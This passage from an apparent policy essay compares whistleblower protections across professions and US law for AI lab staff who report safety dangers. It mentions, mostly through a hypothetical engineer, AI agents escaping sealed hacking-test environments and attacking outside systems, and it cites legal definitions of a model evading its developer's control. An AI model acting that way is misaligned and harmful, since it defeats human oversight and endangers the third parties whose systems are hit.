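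Pay can make this worse. Homewood and colleagues cite a study which found that people who share a reward may act dishonestly as a group. At a lab, that reward might be a successful launch or a higher share price. Staff may also worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Companies have a legal reason to discourage frankness, because a review showing they ignored a known danger could help someone sue them. This evidence doesn't measure how often AI lab staff censor themselves, but most of the causes are present at the labs.

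Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protections and clear instructions about what employees should share. They also suggest bonuses for following the framework. These could backfire with an outside reviewer, since a team that would lose its bonus if the reviewer found a breach has a reason to hide it.

Clear instructions would have helped most in October's dispute, and Korbak has since called for them. Staff who deal with evaluators would benefit from five written rules:

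- The company names the people each employee may talk to and the subjects they may discuss, and updates the list when an outsider takes on another role.
- It approves a messaging system for these conversations, says how long to keep the messages, and explains whether personal phones and disappearing messages are allowed.
- Before sharing a document, an employee can send it to a named reviewer, who must approve or refuse it in writing within two working days.
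- If a safety concern involves a forbidden subject, the employee can take it to a named member of the board's safety committee.
- An employee who follows these rules in good faith is not punished if the reviewer makes a mistake, and anyone the company dismisses for breaking them receives written reasons.

Greenblatt's two roles show why the list of contacts needs to be specific. He worked for METR on the attack logs and for Redwood on the proposal about reasoning, so an employee could have permission to discuss one subject with him but not the other. A rule that merely allowed contact with "approved safety organisations" would leave it unclear which subjects the employee could discuss with him.

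The reviewer's deadline matters because an evaluation may last only a few weeks. The July pilot lasted three weeks, and a reviewer who took ten days to review each document could have blocked much of it without refusing a request.

These rules would not reveal a manager's real motive for a dismissal. A company could still accuse an employee of saying something improper in a private interview, of which there may be no record. If the company keeps recordings to prevent this, the interviews lose the privacy that makes them useful. The evaluator could instead keep the only recording and release it in a dispute if the employee agrees, but the company would have to trust the evaluator to store it safely.

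## Double binds in other professions

Written rules about whom to tell about a problem, and in what order, would be new to most AI researchers, but older professions have used them for decades. Lawyers, auditors, engineers, nurses and pilots all learn things that a client or employer would rather keep private and that could hurt other people if nobody speaks up. Each profession eases this conflict in its own way, and some ways work much better than others.

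### Lawyers

Lawyers keep their clients' secrets because clients who fear exposure would not tell them the truth. But a lawyer may learn that keeping a secret will hurt someone else. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6* is a model that each state adapts. It forbids a lawyer to reveal information about a client's case without the client's consent, but one of its exceptions lets the lawyer disclose what is necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm".

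An exception of this kind did not help Alton Logan, whom Chicago police arrested over the murder of a security guard in January 1982. Andrew Wilson told his own public defenders, Dale Coventry and Jamie Kunz, that he was the killer. The Los Angeles Times' *Murder verdict sealed by silence* recounts that the two lawyers signed a notarized statement that Logan was innocent and locked it in a metal box. They asked legal scholars, ethics commissions and the bar association for a way to help him, and all of them said there was none. They planned to appeal to the governor if a court sentenced Logan to death, but he got life in prison, so they stayed silent.

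Coventry asked Wilson whether he could reveal the confession after Wilson's death, and Wilson agreed. Wilson died in November 2007, and the lawyers came forward two months later. Logan left prison in 2008, after 26 years, and Our Weekly's *Chicago to pay $10.2 million to innocent man* (2013) reports that a judge certified his innocence in 2009. Massachusetts now lets lawyers break a confidence to prevent a wrongful imprisonment, but most states do not.

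Until August 2001, the model rule's exception for deaths covered only imminent ones. FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA legal ethics rule underscores lawyers competing obligations* shows the effect with an invented company that dumps plutonium. The plutonium would take years to reach the groundwater, so the company's lawyer had to keep quiet. Under the present wording, the lawyer may speak even if the dumping is legal, which makes this exception broader than most whistleblower laws.

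State rules vary considerably, however. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) requires lawyers to disclose confidential information to prevent a reasonably certain death, while the model rule only permits this. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, permits disclosure only to prevent a crime likely to kill or seriously injure someone. A lab's lawyer there who learns of a deadly but lawful danger has to rely on persuading the client.

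A company lawyer's client is the organisation, but its managers instruct the lawyer and can dismiss them. Simon (2016), in *Duties to Organizational Clients*, calls confusing the two the "Managerialist Fallacy". The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023) covers lawyers who know that someone in the company is breaking the law in a way likely to injure the company substantially. They must normally take the matter to a higher authority inside the company, and if necessary to the highest, usually the board. If the board fails to deal with a clear violation, and substantial injury to the company is reasonably certain, the lawyer may disclose information outside the company, but only as much as is needed to prevent that injury. D.C. Bar's *Rules of Professional Conduct* and California's version of the rule omit this permission to disclose.

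Injury to the public doesn't count under Rule 1.13 unless it also injures the company, for instance through lawsuits. Under the official comment, reproduced in the Maine Rules of Professional Conduct (*Me. R. Prof. Cond. 1.13*), lawyers should also leave policy and operations to the managers, including decisions "entailing serious risk". The rule therefore doesn't allow a lawyer who merely thinks a launch is reckless to take the matter outside the company.

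Congress wanted something stricter for companies that sell shares to the public. After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, it told the SEC in 2002 to write minimum standards for their lawyers. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *17 CFR Part 205* (2012) sets out a procedure that lawyers call reporting up the ladder:

1. A lawyer who comes across credible evidence of a material violation of securities law, a breach of duty to the company or something similar must report it to the chief legal officer at once. The lawyer may include the chief executive.
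2. The chief legal officer must look into it and, unless there was no violation, take all reasonable steps to make the company respond properly. Either way, the reporting lawyer gets an answer.
3. If no appropriate response comes within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the board's audit committee, to another committee of independent directors or, if there is neither, to the full board. A lawyer who reasonably expects the chief legal officer and chief executive to ignore the report may start here.
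4. A lawyer who is still dissatisfied must explain why to everyone who received the report.
5. The lawyer may also tell the SEC, without the company's consent, in order to prevent or repair a violation that causes substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or to stop the company lying to the SEC.

A junior lawyer can satisfy the rule by telling a supervisor, who must then report the matter to someone more senior. A company may also set up a special committee to receive such reports, and a lawyer who reports to it has no duty to judge the response. Junior lawyers are therefore spared much of the worry about whether they have done enough. The rule has covered Anthropic's lawyers since the company's listing, if not earlier, but OpenAI is still private.

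When the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule in 2003, it put off deciding on a "noisy withdrawal" provision, under which a lawyer whom the board had ignored would resign and tell the SEC they had done so. It never adopted one. In *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI’s Corporate Governance*, Lee (2022), then a serving SEC commissioner, said the agency had "never brought a single case" over a breach of the rule in nearly twenty years. A lawyer who stays silent has therefore had little reason to fear the SEC, though the lack of cases doesn't show that lawyers ignore the rule, since a successful internal report leaves no public trace.

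A lawyer who does report may well fear the employer's response. Sanford Wadler was general counsel of Bio-Rad, a California maker of laboratory equipment. In a February 2013 memo, he told the audit committee that he suspected bribery in the company's Chinese business and that senior managers must have known. Two days after hearing about the memo, the chief executive, Norman Schwartz, told the head of human resources that Wadler had been acting "a little bizarre". An outside law firm found no evidence of a violation in China, and Schwartz dismissed Wadler three days after the firm reported its findings.

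A jury awarded Wadler about $11 million in 2017. In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (Bennett, 2019), the appeals court threw out roughly $3 million of it because one of the laws he had relied on does not protect purely internal reports. It upheld nearly $8 million under California law. Wadler had reported to the people the SEC wants lawyers to report to, and he won after nearly six years even though he was apparently wrong about China.

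### Auditors

An outside auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays for the audit and expects its affairs to stay private. An auditor who discovers a crime has to choose between the people who rely on the audit and a client that can hire another firm.

American law makes part of that choice for the auditor. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995 and which stands in the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1*, requires audits to include procedures for detecting illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the accounts. It then lays down what follows a discovery:

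1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act probably occurred and how it affects the accounts, informs management, and makes sure the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
2. If the effect is material, nobody has put things right, and the failure would justify an unfavourable audit report or a resignation, the auditor reports to the full board.
3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
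4. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. Resigning does not remove that duty.

The company gets the first chance to report itself, but if the board misses the deadline, the auditor must report without delay. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over the report's contents. The duty to report is a great relief to the individual accountant, because she can tell an angry client that the law requires it.

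But the reporting deadline starts only after the auditor has reached several unwelcome conclusions. The SEC alleged in 2003 that the accounting firm KPMG had let the copier company Xerox overstate its results for years, and had broken Section 10A among other rules. According to the SEC, when a lead partner questioned some of the accounting, Xerox complained and KPMG replaced him, so the legal duty to report did not stop the client from influencing who would judge whether there was anything to report. KPMG paid about $22 million in 2005 to settle, without admitting wrongdoing.

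Section 10A reports are very rare. GAO counted about thirty in the first seven years. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities*, a summary of a 2025 SEC notice, cites the agency's estimate of five hours of extra paperwork a year for all companies combined. Defenders can argue that reports are rare because boards fix problems for fear of the next step, but auditors could also be avoiding the conclusions that trigger the reporting process. The count alone doesn't show which happens more.

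Accountants in many other countries follow a standard called NOCLAR (non-compliance with laws and regulations), which the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants brought into force in July 2017. An accountant who learns that a client is breaking the law, including environmental or safety law, should raise it with management, then with the board, and then consider whether the public interest calls for telling an authority. Telling an authority in good faith does not breach the duty of confidentiality. In exceptional cases, an accountant who expects an imminent violation that would cause substantial harm can go straight to the authority.

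In 2012, the board had first proposed making some of these disclosures compulsory, but it dropped that requirement after accountants objected. The American Institute of CPAs adopted a weaker version, effective in 2023, under which members need the client's consent to go to an authority unless the law requires the disclosure. There is little public evidence on how often accountants use the international right. An accountant who uses it can still be asked by the client why she chose to, a question that an auditor reporting under Section 10A never has to answer.

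### Engineers

Engineers owe their employer loyal work and owe a product's users an honest opinion of its safety. Roger Boisjoly, the shuttle engineer in Davis's argument about complicity, worked on booster seals at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor. In July 1985 he wrote to a vice president that a failure of the rubber O-rings in the booster joints could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA's booster managers objected strongly. The engineers' evidence was weaker than it looks in hindsight, because seals had also been damaged on a warm day and the charts left out the flights with no damage. Even so, the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, when normally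 a contractor had to show that it was safe.

Thiokol then asked for a few minutes off the line. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again. A senior manager told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

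The presidential commission on the accident found that the NASA officials with the final say on the launch had never heard about the engineers' objections. Boisjoly had objected repeatedly and plainly, but had no recognised way to raise the matter above his own managers and NASA's booster managers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a vice president in Utah signed and faxed it instead.

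Both men gave evidence to the commission, and Thiokol took away some of their responsibilities. After members of Congress threatened its contracts, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the boosters. Colleagues shunned Boisjoly, and he went on medical leave and never returned.

Engineers in the nuclear industry have more legal protection. Section 211 of the federal Energy Reorganization Act protects employees of plant operators and their contractors who report safety problems to their employer or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can take the case to federal court if the department hasn't decided within a year. The NRC also forbids agreements that stop workers from talking to it. If an operator retaliates, the NRC can fine it or suspend or revoke the licence it needs to run a reactor.

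Managers at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had for years punished workers who raised safety concerns. In October 1996, with all three reactors shut, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant's owner to let an independent third party oversee its treatment of such workers before any reactor could restart. Two reactors restarted, in 1998 and 1999, and the third never did. A law against retaliation had been in force throughout those years, so it plainly had not been enough without the threat of keeping the reactors shut.

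The NRC has a separate procedure for disputes among its own staff. An employee who disagrees with an agency decision on technical grounds, and has failed to resolve the disagreement informally, can file a "differing professional opinion". A senior official appoints a small panel of people not involved in the dispute, and the employee may propose one of them. The panel writes a report, the official issues a written decision, and the employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff. The employee can also ask the NRC to publish the file.

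Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013 to argue that the plant should shut until its owner had shown that vital equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his opinion in 2014, and then his appeal, but it published its reasons and he was still working for the agency. A procedure that gives dissenters an explanation and lets them carry on with their jobs is worth having even when they lose, particularly where experts honestly differ. But it doesn't protect everyone. In an internal NRC study in 2018, some staff who had used the agency's routes for disagreement complained of reprisal or said they feared it.

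### Nurses

Nurses must both protect patients from unsafe care and keep patients' records private. In a small town, a nurse's employer may be the only hospital for miles.

Anne Mitchell and Vickilyn Galle had worked for many years at a Winkler County hospital in Kermit, Texas. In April 2009 they wrote anonymously to the state medical board about a doctor, Rolando Arafiles, whom they thought dangerous. They believed their duties as nurses required them to report him. They listed patients' file numbers, without names, to help the board find the cases.

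Arafiles complained to the sheriff, who was his friend and patient. The sheriff searched the nurses' computers, found the letter, and identified them. The hospital dismissed both, and prosecutors charged them with misuse of official information, a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison. The medical board protested that it depends on such letters. Federal privacy rules allow health workers to give patient information to an oversight agency.

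Prosecutors dropped the case against Galle just before trial. In February 2010 a jury acquitted Mitchell in less than an hour. The two nurses later settled a civil suit for $750,000. Over the next two years courts sentenced the sheriff, the county attorney, the hospital's former administrator and Arafiles to short jail terms, and Arafiles gave up his medical licence.

The nurses eventually prevailed on every important legal point, but the law had not protected them from the search, the dismissals or eight months under indictment. Texas responded in 2011 by giving nurses who report in good faith immunity from criminal liability as well as from civil suits. The immunity should make a prosecutor hesitate, but it may not stop one, since the prosecution of Mitchell and Galle went ahead even though it was already groundless.

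Texas also has a "safe harbor" law for nurses. A nurse who believes that an assignment would breach her duty to patients can say so on a form before starting it and ask a committee of peers to review it. Meanwhile, the employer may not punish her for asking, and the nursing board may not discipline her for carrying out the assignment. She must still refuse anything criminal. A night nurse with twice the usual number of patients can therefore look after them without risking her licence, and the hospital must answer her dated complaint.

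Evidence on whether such laws reduce the strain is mostly indirect. Surveys have found that moral distress is widespread among nurses. In a 2001 survey of 214 American nurses by Mary Corley and colleagues, 15% had at some point left a job because of it. Phyllis Whitehead and colleagues surveyed 592 staff at a Virginia health system in 2015 and found more distress among nurses than among doctors, and less among staff who thought well of their workplace's ethical climate. This doesn't prove that a better climate would help, because less distressed people may describe their workplace more favorably. Understaffing was a leading source of distress in the 2001 survey, and whistleblower laws don't increase staffing.

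### Pilots

Pilots must follow aviation rules and should warn others about hazards, but they often discover a hazard because they have just broken a rule. Reporting it could mean confessing to the agency that can suspend their licence.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

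The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to their regulator. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the programme the following year and still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts read each report, may phone the pilot for details, and then remove anything that would identify anyone involved. They return the identifying slip with a date stamp, so the pilot can prove she reported even though NASA keeps no record of who did.

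The stamped slip is valuable because the FAA offers limited immunity in return. It will still record a violation that it discovers by other means, but will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years; and
- she sent the report within ten days.

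The FAA has committed not to punish anyone on the basis of the safety reports that NASA collects, unless they concern crimes or accidents. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached. The scheme does not protect a pilot who deliberately breaks a rule, for example by flying low over a friend's house.

NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976 and now gets around 100,000 in an ordinary year. No other device in this section has been used nearly as much. This use shows that flight crews, controllers and mechanics trust the system, but it doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment have also improved. The reports also can't show how common an error is, because people choose whether to send them, and those who want immunity have an extra reason to.

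### What AI labs could copy

| Device | Clearest example | Could AI labs copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| A duty or right that overrides secrecy | Lawyers preventing deaths; accountants under NOCLAR | Yes, by writing it into their NDAs |
| A fixed order of recipients | Auditors under Section 10A | Yes, if they define what starts the process |
| A neutral recipient | NASA, for pilots | Only together, and anonymity would be hard to keep |
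| Immunity for the reporter | The FAA's waiver of penalties | Yes, but only from the lab's own penalties |
| A licence that gives standing against the employer | Airline captains | No, though they can require a safety signature |

A lab's NDA could include a paragraph permitting disclosure to a named official when an employee reasonably believes that a model poses a serious danger to life. The paragraph would be better without the words "reasonably certain". Lawyers can work with that standard because they mostly deal with known hazards, such as poison in the ground. A researcher who thinks a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe could not meet it, but should still be able to tell someone.

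Labs already have parts of a reporting chain, such as the safety committee on OpenAI's board. Section 10A adds deadlines and a next step that does not depend on anyone's courage. It can set these rules because accountants broadly agree on what makes a misstatement material, whereas AI researchers have no comparable agreement about what makes a model too dangerous. But a lab can tie deadlines to facts that its own safety framework defines. If a model crosses a published danger threshold and the promised safeguards are missing, the safety team could have one day to tell the board, and the board one more day to notify the state. This would not catch dangers that the framework does not cover.

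Labs could easily adopt two smaller rules. The American Bar Association requires a lawyer who believes that her company dismissed her for reporting a violation to make sure the board learns of the dismissal. If a lab told its board before dismissing anyone who had recently raised a safety concern, the directors could question the decision before it took effect. With a form like the one Texas nurses use, an on-call engineer whose manager wants to continue a doubtful test could record an objection, carry on, and leave a committee to decide by morning. She also needs the power to stop the test if she thinks it is about to hurt someone outside the company.

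A neutral recipient for reports has appeal after the summer of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta might each have noticed sooner that their models were hacking real systems if they had known what the others were seeing. Similarly, United's pilots had a warning in 1974 that TWA's pilots needed but didn't have. The labs could jointly pay an independent body to collect near misses, remove identifying details and circulate the lessons. Removing a name from one of NASA's 100,000 reports hides the pilot quite well, but there are only a few frontier labs, and a report about an unusual training run might point to a team of six. The body would therefore have to wait and combine several incidents before publishing, while the same flaw may be active elsewhere.

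Pilots mainly fear the regulator, so the regulator can grant them immunity, but lab employees mainly fear the lab, so their immunity would have to come from the lab. A lab can promise not to punish an employee who accidentally breaches its information rules and reports the breach within, say, ten days. If Jasmine Wang's account is right, a rule like the FAA's would have protected her from being fired over the executive's email she opened by mistake. But no lab can promise immunity from prosecution over export-controlled or classified material.

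Licensing is the hardest protection to reproduce at an AI lab. American law gives an airline captain final authority over the operation of the aircraft, so she may refuse to take off in a storm. Any replacement the airline finds holds the same licence and faces the same penalties for a reckless flight. Allan McDonald had no such backing when he refused to sign Thiokol's recommendation to launch the Challenger shuttle, and a more willing colleague signed within hours.

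A lab could require a safety researcher's signature before each launch and forbid managers from replacing that researcher during the review. But the company could drop the requirement whenever it wanted. To make it binding, a government would have to decide who is competent to sign and what they must check, as it does for pilots and nurses. Researchers do not yet agree on which tests would show that a frontier model is safe, so an examiner would have little settled knowledge to test them on.

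## Which disclosures the law protects

Lab employees have no licensing board to support them, so an engineer whose lab punishes her for giving a warning usually has to rely on a whistleblower law. Each of these laws sets conditions on who is protected, what they must believe, and whom they must report to. An employee who fails any of these conditions has no claim under that law, even if her warning was sound.

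In a hypothetical case set in June 2026, an engineer at a frontier lab maintains the sealed environments in which agents practise breaking into computers. She learns from a log that one agent has reached the internet, and she believes the next test could send agents into live systems, including some that hospitals rely on. As far as she can tell, the lab is breaking no law. Breaking into a live system might be a crime if a person did it on purpose, but nobody at the lab intends that. She tells her manager, who decides to run the test anyway. She then tells a government official and, when nothing happens, a reporter.

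### California

The whistleblower section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. The engineer may not, because the lab can argue that her job is to keep the test environments running, not to judge risk. Labs must give covered employees a notice of their rights, so a lab that had sent her one would struggle to make that argument. If she has never received one, she should find out why before relying on SB 53.

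Suppose she does qualify. She also needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the lab's work on a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

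- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Agents that leave a test and attack strangers' computers fit the second and third descriptions well, but the engineer will have more trouble showing that the harm meets the numerical thresholds. Thirty break-ins that each did $50 million of damage would total $1.5 billion, but they would count only if they formed a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. Even a billion-dollar loss may not be enough if it endangers nobody's health or safety.

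As far as is known, the July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The lab would cite this as evidence that she had exaggerated. But her protection under SB 53 depends on what she had reasonable cause to believe in June, when she could not know which systems the agents would choose. She would have a fair case if her log showed a route to hospital systems, but a weak one if it showed only an internet connection. Courts have had less than a year to consider how likely a catastrophe must be for the law to protect a disclosure.

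SB 53 protects an employee who reports to her manager, a covered colleague with authority to investigate, the state attorney general or a federal authority. The list does not include journalists or California's Office of Emergency Services, even though labs must report their incidents to that office and it also accepts reports from the public.

The state's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees whatever their job. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, they may report to any government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that a report is protected even if the recipient already knew about the problem, so the engineer's report would still be protected if her manager had already seen the log. But she must have reasonable cause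 to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. CSUDH's staff notice, *Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists unsafe working conditions as one ground that does not depend on illegality, but that ground concerns the safety of employees, not of a hospital's patients.

She should therefore read her lab's safety framework before she speaks to anyone. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which must cover risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Kodama and Chen explain that any California employee may report a suspected breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5. If her lab promised in its framework to run cybersecurity tests without internet access, her log is evidence of a breach, and she no longer has to predict how many people might die. The log would help her much less if the lab had not made that promise.

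Section 1102.5 has an exception that allows employers to act against someone who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. Federal immunity for trade secrets disclosed in confidence to an official prevents a lawsuit over the disclosure, but does not stop the lab from dismissing the employee who made it. SB 53's whistleblower section has no exception for trade secrets. An engineer who has to rely on section 1102.5 would do best to leave out the network's design when reporting that agents can reach the internet.

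### New York and Illinois

Since January 2022, New York has protected employees who warn about dangerous activity, even if the activity is legal. Labor Law section 740 covers an employee who reasonably believes that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of casualties. If the engineer works in New York and can explain how the test might disrupt a hospital, she should be protected when she tells her manager. But if only private code is at risk, she may have trouble arguing that this is a danger to health or safety.

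New York's Section 740 requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body (*NY Whistleblower Law*, 2025). The engineer did this by telling her manager. Exceptions include cases where the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy or conceal evidence, or that a supervisor already knows and won't act (Hogan Lovells, *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments*). Another exception covers imminent and serious danger to the public. Section 740 does not protect disclosure to a reporter, so the lab could lawfully dismiss her for the newspaper interview, even though it could not lawfully punish her for her first two reports.

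New York's RAISE Act doesn't help her, since it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described the protections in an early version of the bill, but the legislature appears to have dropped them, leaving employees to rely on section 740. The act will still help employees indirectly, because once it imposes new duties on a lab, they can report a breach of those duties without having to prove a danger.

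Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and name New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception. Since 1 January 2025, its *Whistleblower Act* has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Good faith is a lower standard than New York's reasonable belief. The employee can report to a supervisor, a company officer, a board member or a government agency, and does not have to report internally first. An engineer at a lab's Chicago office would therefore be protected for her first two reports, but not for the third.

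The Illinois act forbids company policies that stop employees from reporting violations of the law to the government, but that ban does not mention policies that stop them from reporting dangers that break no law. A lab is not allowed to punish the Chicago engineer for reporting such a danger, but it can leave her with an NDA that seems to prohibit the report.

Illinois also has a law for frontier labs, SB 315, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of it. It takes effect in January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a covered employee in almost the same words as California's SB 53 and uses the same test of danger from a catastrophic risk. One improvement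 on SB 53 is that employees may also report to the state emergency agency that receives the labs' own incident reports.

The engineer in Chicago will still do better under the older act if a danger breaks no law, since that act covers employees outside the safety team and does not require a catastrophe. SB 315 leaves those rights in place. It mainly helps her by giving the lab more legal duties, so more of the failures she sees will be breaches she can report.

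### Federal laws on fraud and government contracts

No general federal law protects private-sector employees who report a danger. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank in response to financial scandals, and they mainly protect people who report fraud or breaches of securities law.

Sarbanes-Oxley, passed in 2002, covers employees of publicly traded companies and those companies' contractors. An employee who reasonably believes that someone has committed certain kinds of fraud or broken an SEC rule is protected when reporting it to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. In 2011 the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that the statute does not protect leaks to the press, and ruled against two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a Seattle newspaper.

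Coverage therefore depends on whether a lab has listed its shares. Employees of Google and Meta have long had this protection. Anthropic's staff gained it when the company listed in November 2026, too late for an engineer who spoke in June. OpenAI is still private. But a listing alone would not have protected the engineer, because a dangerous test is not by itself a fraud on investors. She would also have needed reason to believe that investors were being misled, for example if the lab had assured them that its tests could not reach outside systems and her log indicated otherwise.

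Dodd-Frank, passed in 2010, applies to private companies too, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a vice president had lost his job after reporting suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. For the same reason, Sanford Wadler, the Bio-Rad lawyer, lost part of his award. An OpenAI employee who suspects that the company has misled investors and tells only her manager therefore has no protection under either federal statute, though section 1102.5 would cover her in California.

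Two other laws fit the engineer's case better. 41 U.S.C. § 4712 protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients, and 10 U.S.C. § 4701 does the same for employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors. Both protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. An engineer at one of these companies may therefore have federal protection for warning about a danger that breaks no law, though few discussions of AI whistleblowing mention it.

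A lab would probably reply that these laws exist to protect government contracts, and that an internal test has nothing to do with one. The engineer has a good answer under the defence statute, which lists mismanagement, waste and legal violations connected with a contract, then lists danger to the public separately, without mentioning a contract. Her argument is weaker under the civilian statute, which puts them all in one sentence. As far as public reports show, no court has yet considered how either statute applies to a frontier lab's safety tests.

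The recipients include members of Congress, an agency's inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, and law enforcement. If she reports inside the company, she must tell a manager or other employee responsible for investigating or dealing with misconduct, and her own manager may not have that responsibility. Both laws exclude many disclosures about work for intelligence agencies, which have separate channels. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a lab's federal contract, so an engineer on a government project should check the contract's terms before relying on California law.

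### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect AI employees who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let a foreign country or someone else steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The third ground matters most to the engineer. Because it includes national security, it would also help her if her agents might reach a power grid or an army supplier but not a hospital.

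The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts have interpreted it. The leading case concerned Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, who told *The Washington Post* that she had too few officers to patrol a busy parkway safely. In 2010, an appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. Chambers won her job back the next year. The engineer has a fairly strong case on each point because she can name the test, the date and the fault in the isolation. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model planned for next year will cause a catastrophe has a much harder case because she cannot say when or how the harm would happen. Bullock and Arnold likewise expect the bill not to protect reports about highly speculative future harms.

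The bill may not protect the engineer's first report. It protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, but when she first shows the log to her manager, nobody has yet had a chance to respond. She could argue that running the test with a faulty barrier is already such a failure. A sensible court would probably agree, since otherwise the law would discourage employees from raising a danger early. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

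The bill would protect disclosures inside the company and to government officials, but not to the press. It would use the same test of danger as the law for federal employees, which can also protect disclosures to the press. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to cut marshals from overnight flights to save money on hotels. The agency fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the law could protect his disclosure because no statute specifically prohibited it.

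#### Status and rival proposals

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the standalone bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending when Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) appeared on 5 November. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

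The main rival to Grassley's bill is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It has its own whistleblower protections, along with outside audits and incident reporting for the largest developers. Obernolte also sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill. But the draft would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

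That block could remove protection that some employees already have. SB 53's whistleblower section applies only to frontier developers, so a lab could argue that the federal law had displaced it. Section 1102.5 and the general laws of New York and Illinois apply to employers of all kinds and would probably remain in force. But if the duties in SB 53 no longer applied, an employee would have no breach of them to report under section 1102.5. Congress could avoid this by expressly preserving state whistleblower laws.

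#### Trade secrets and false alarms

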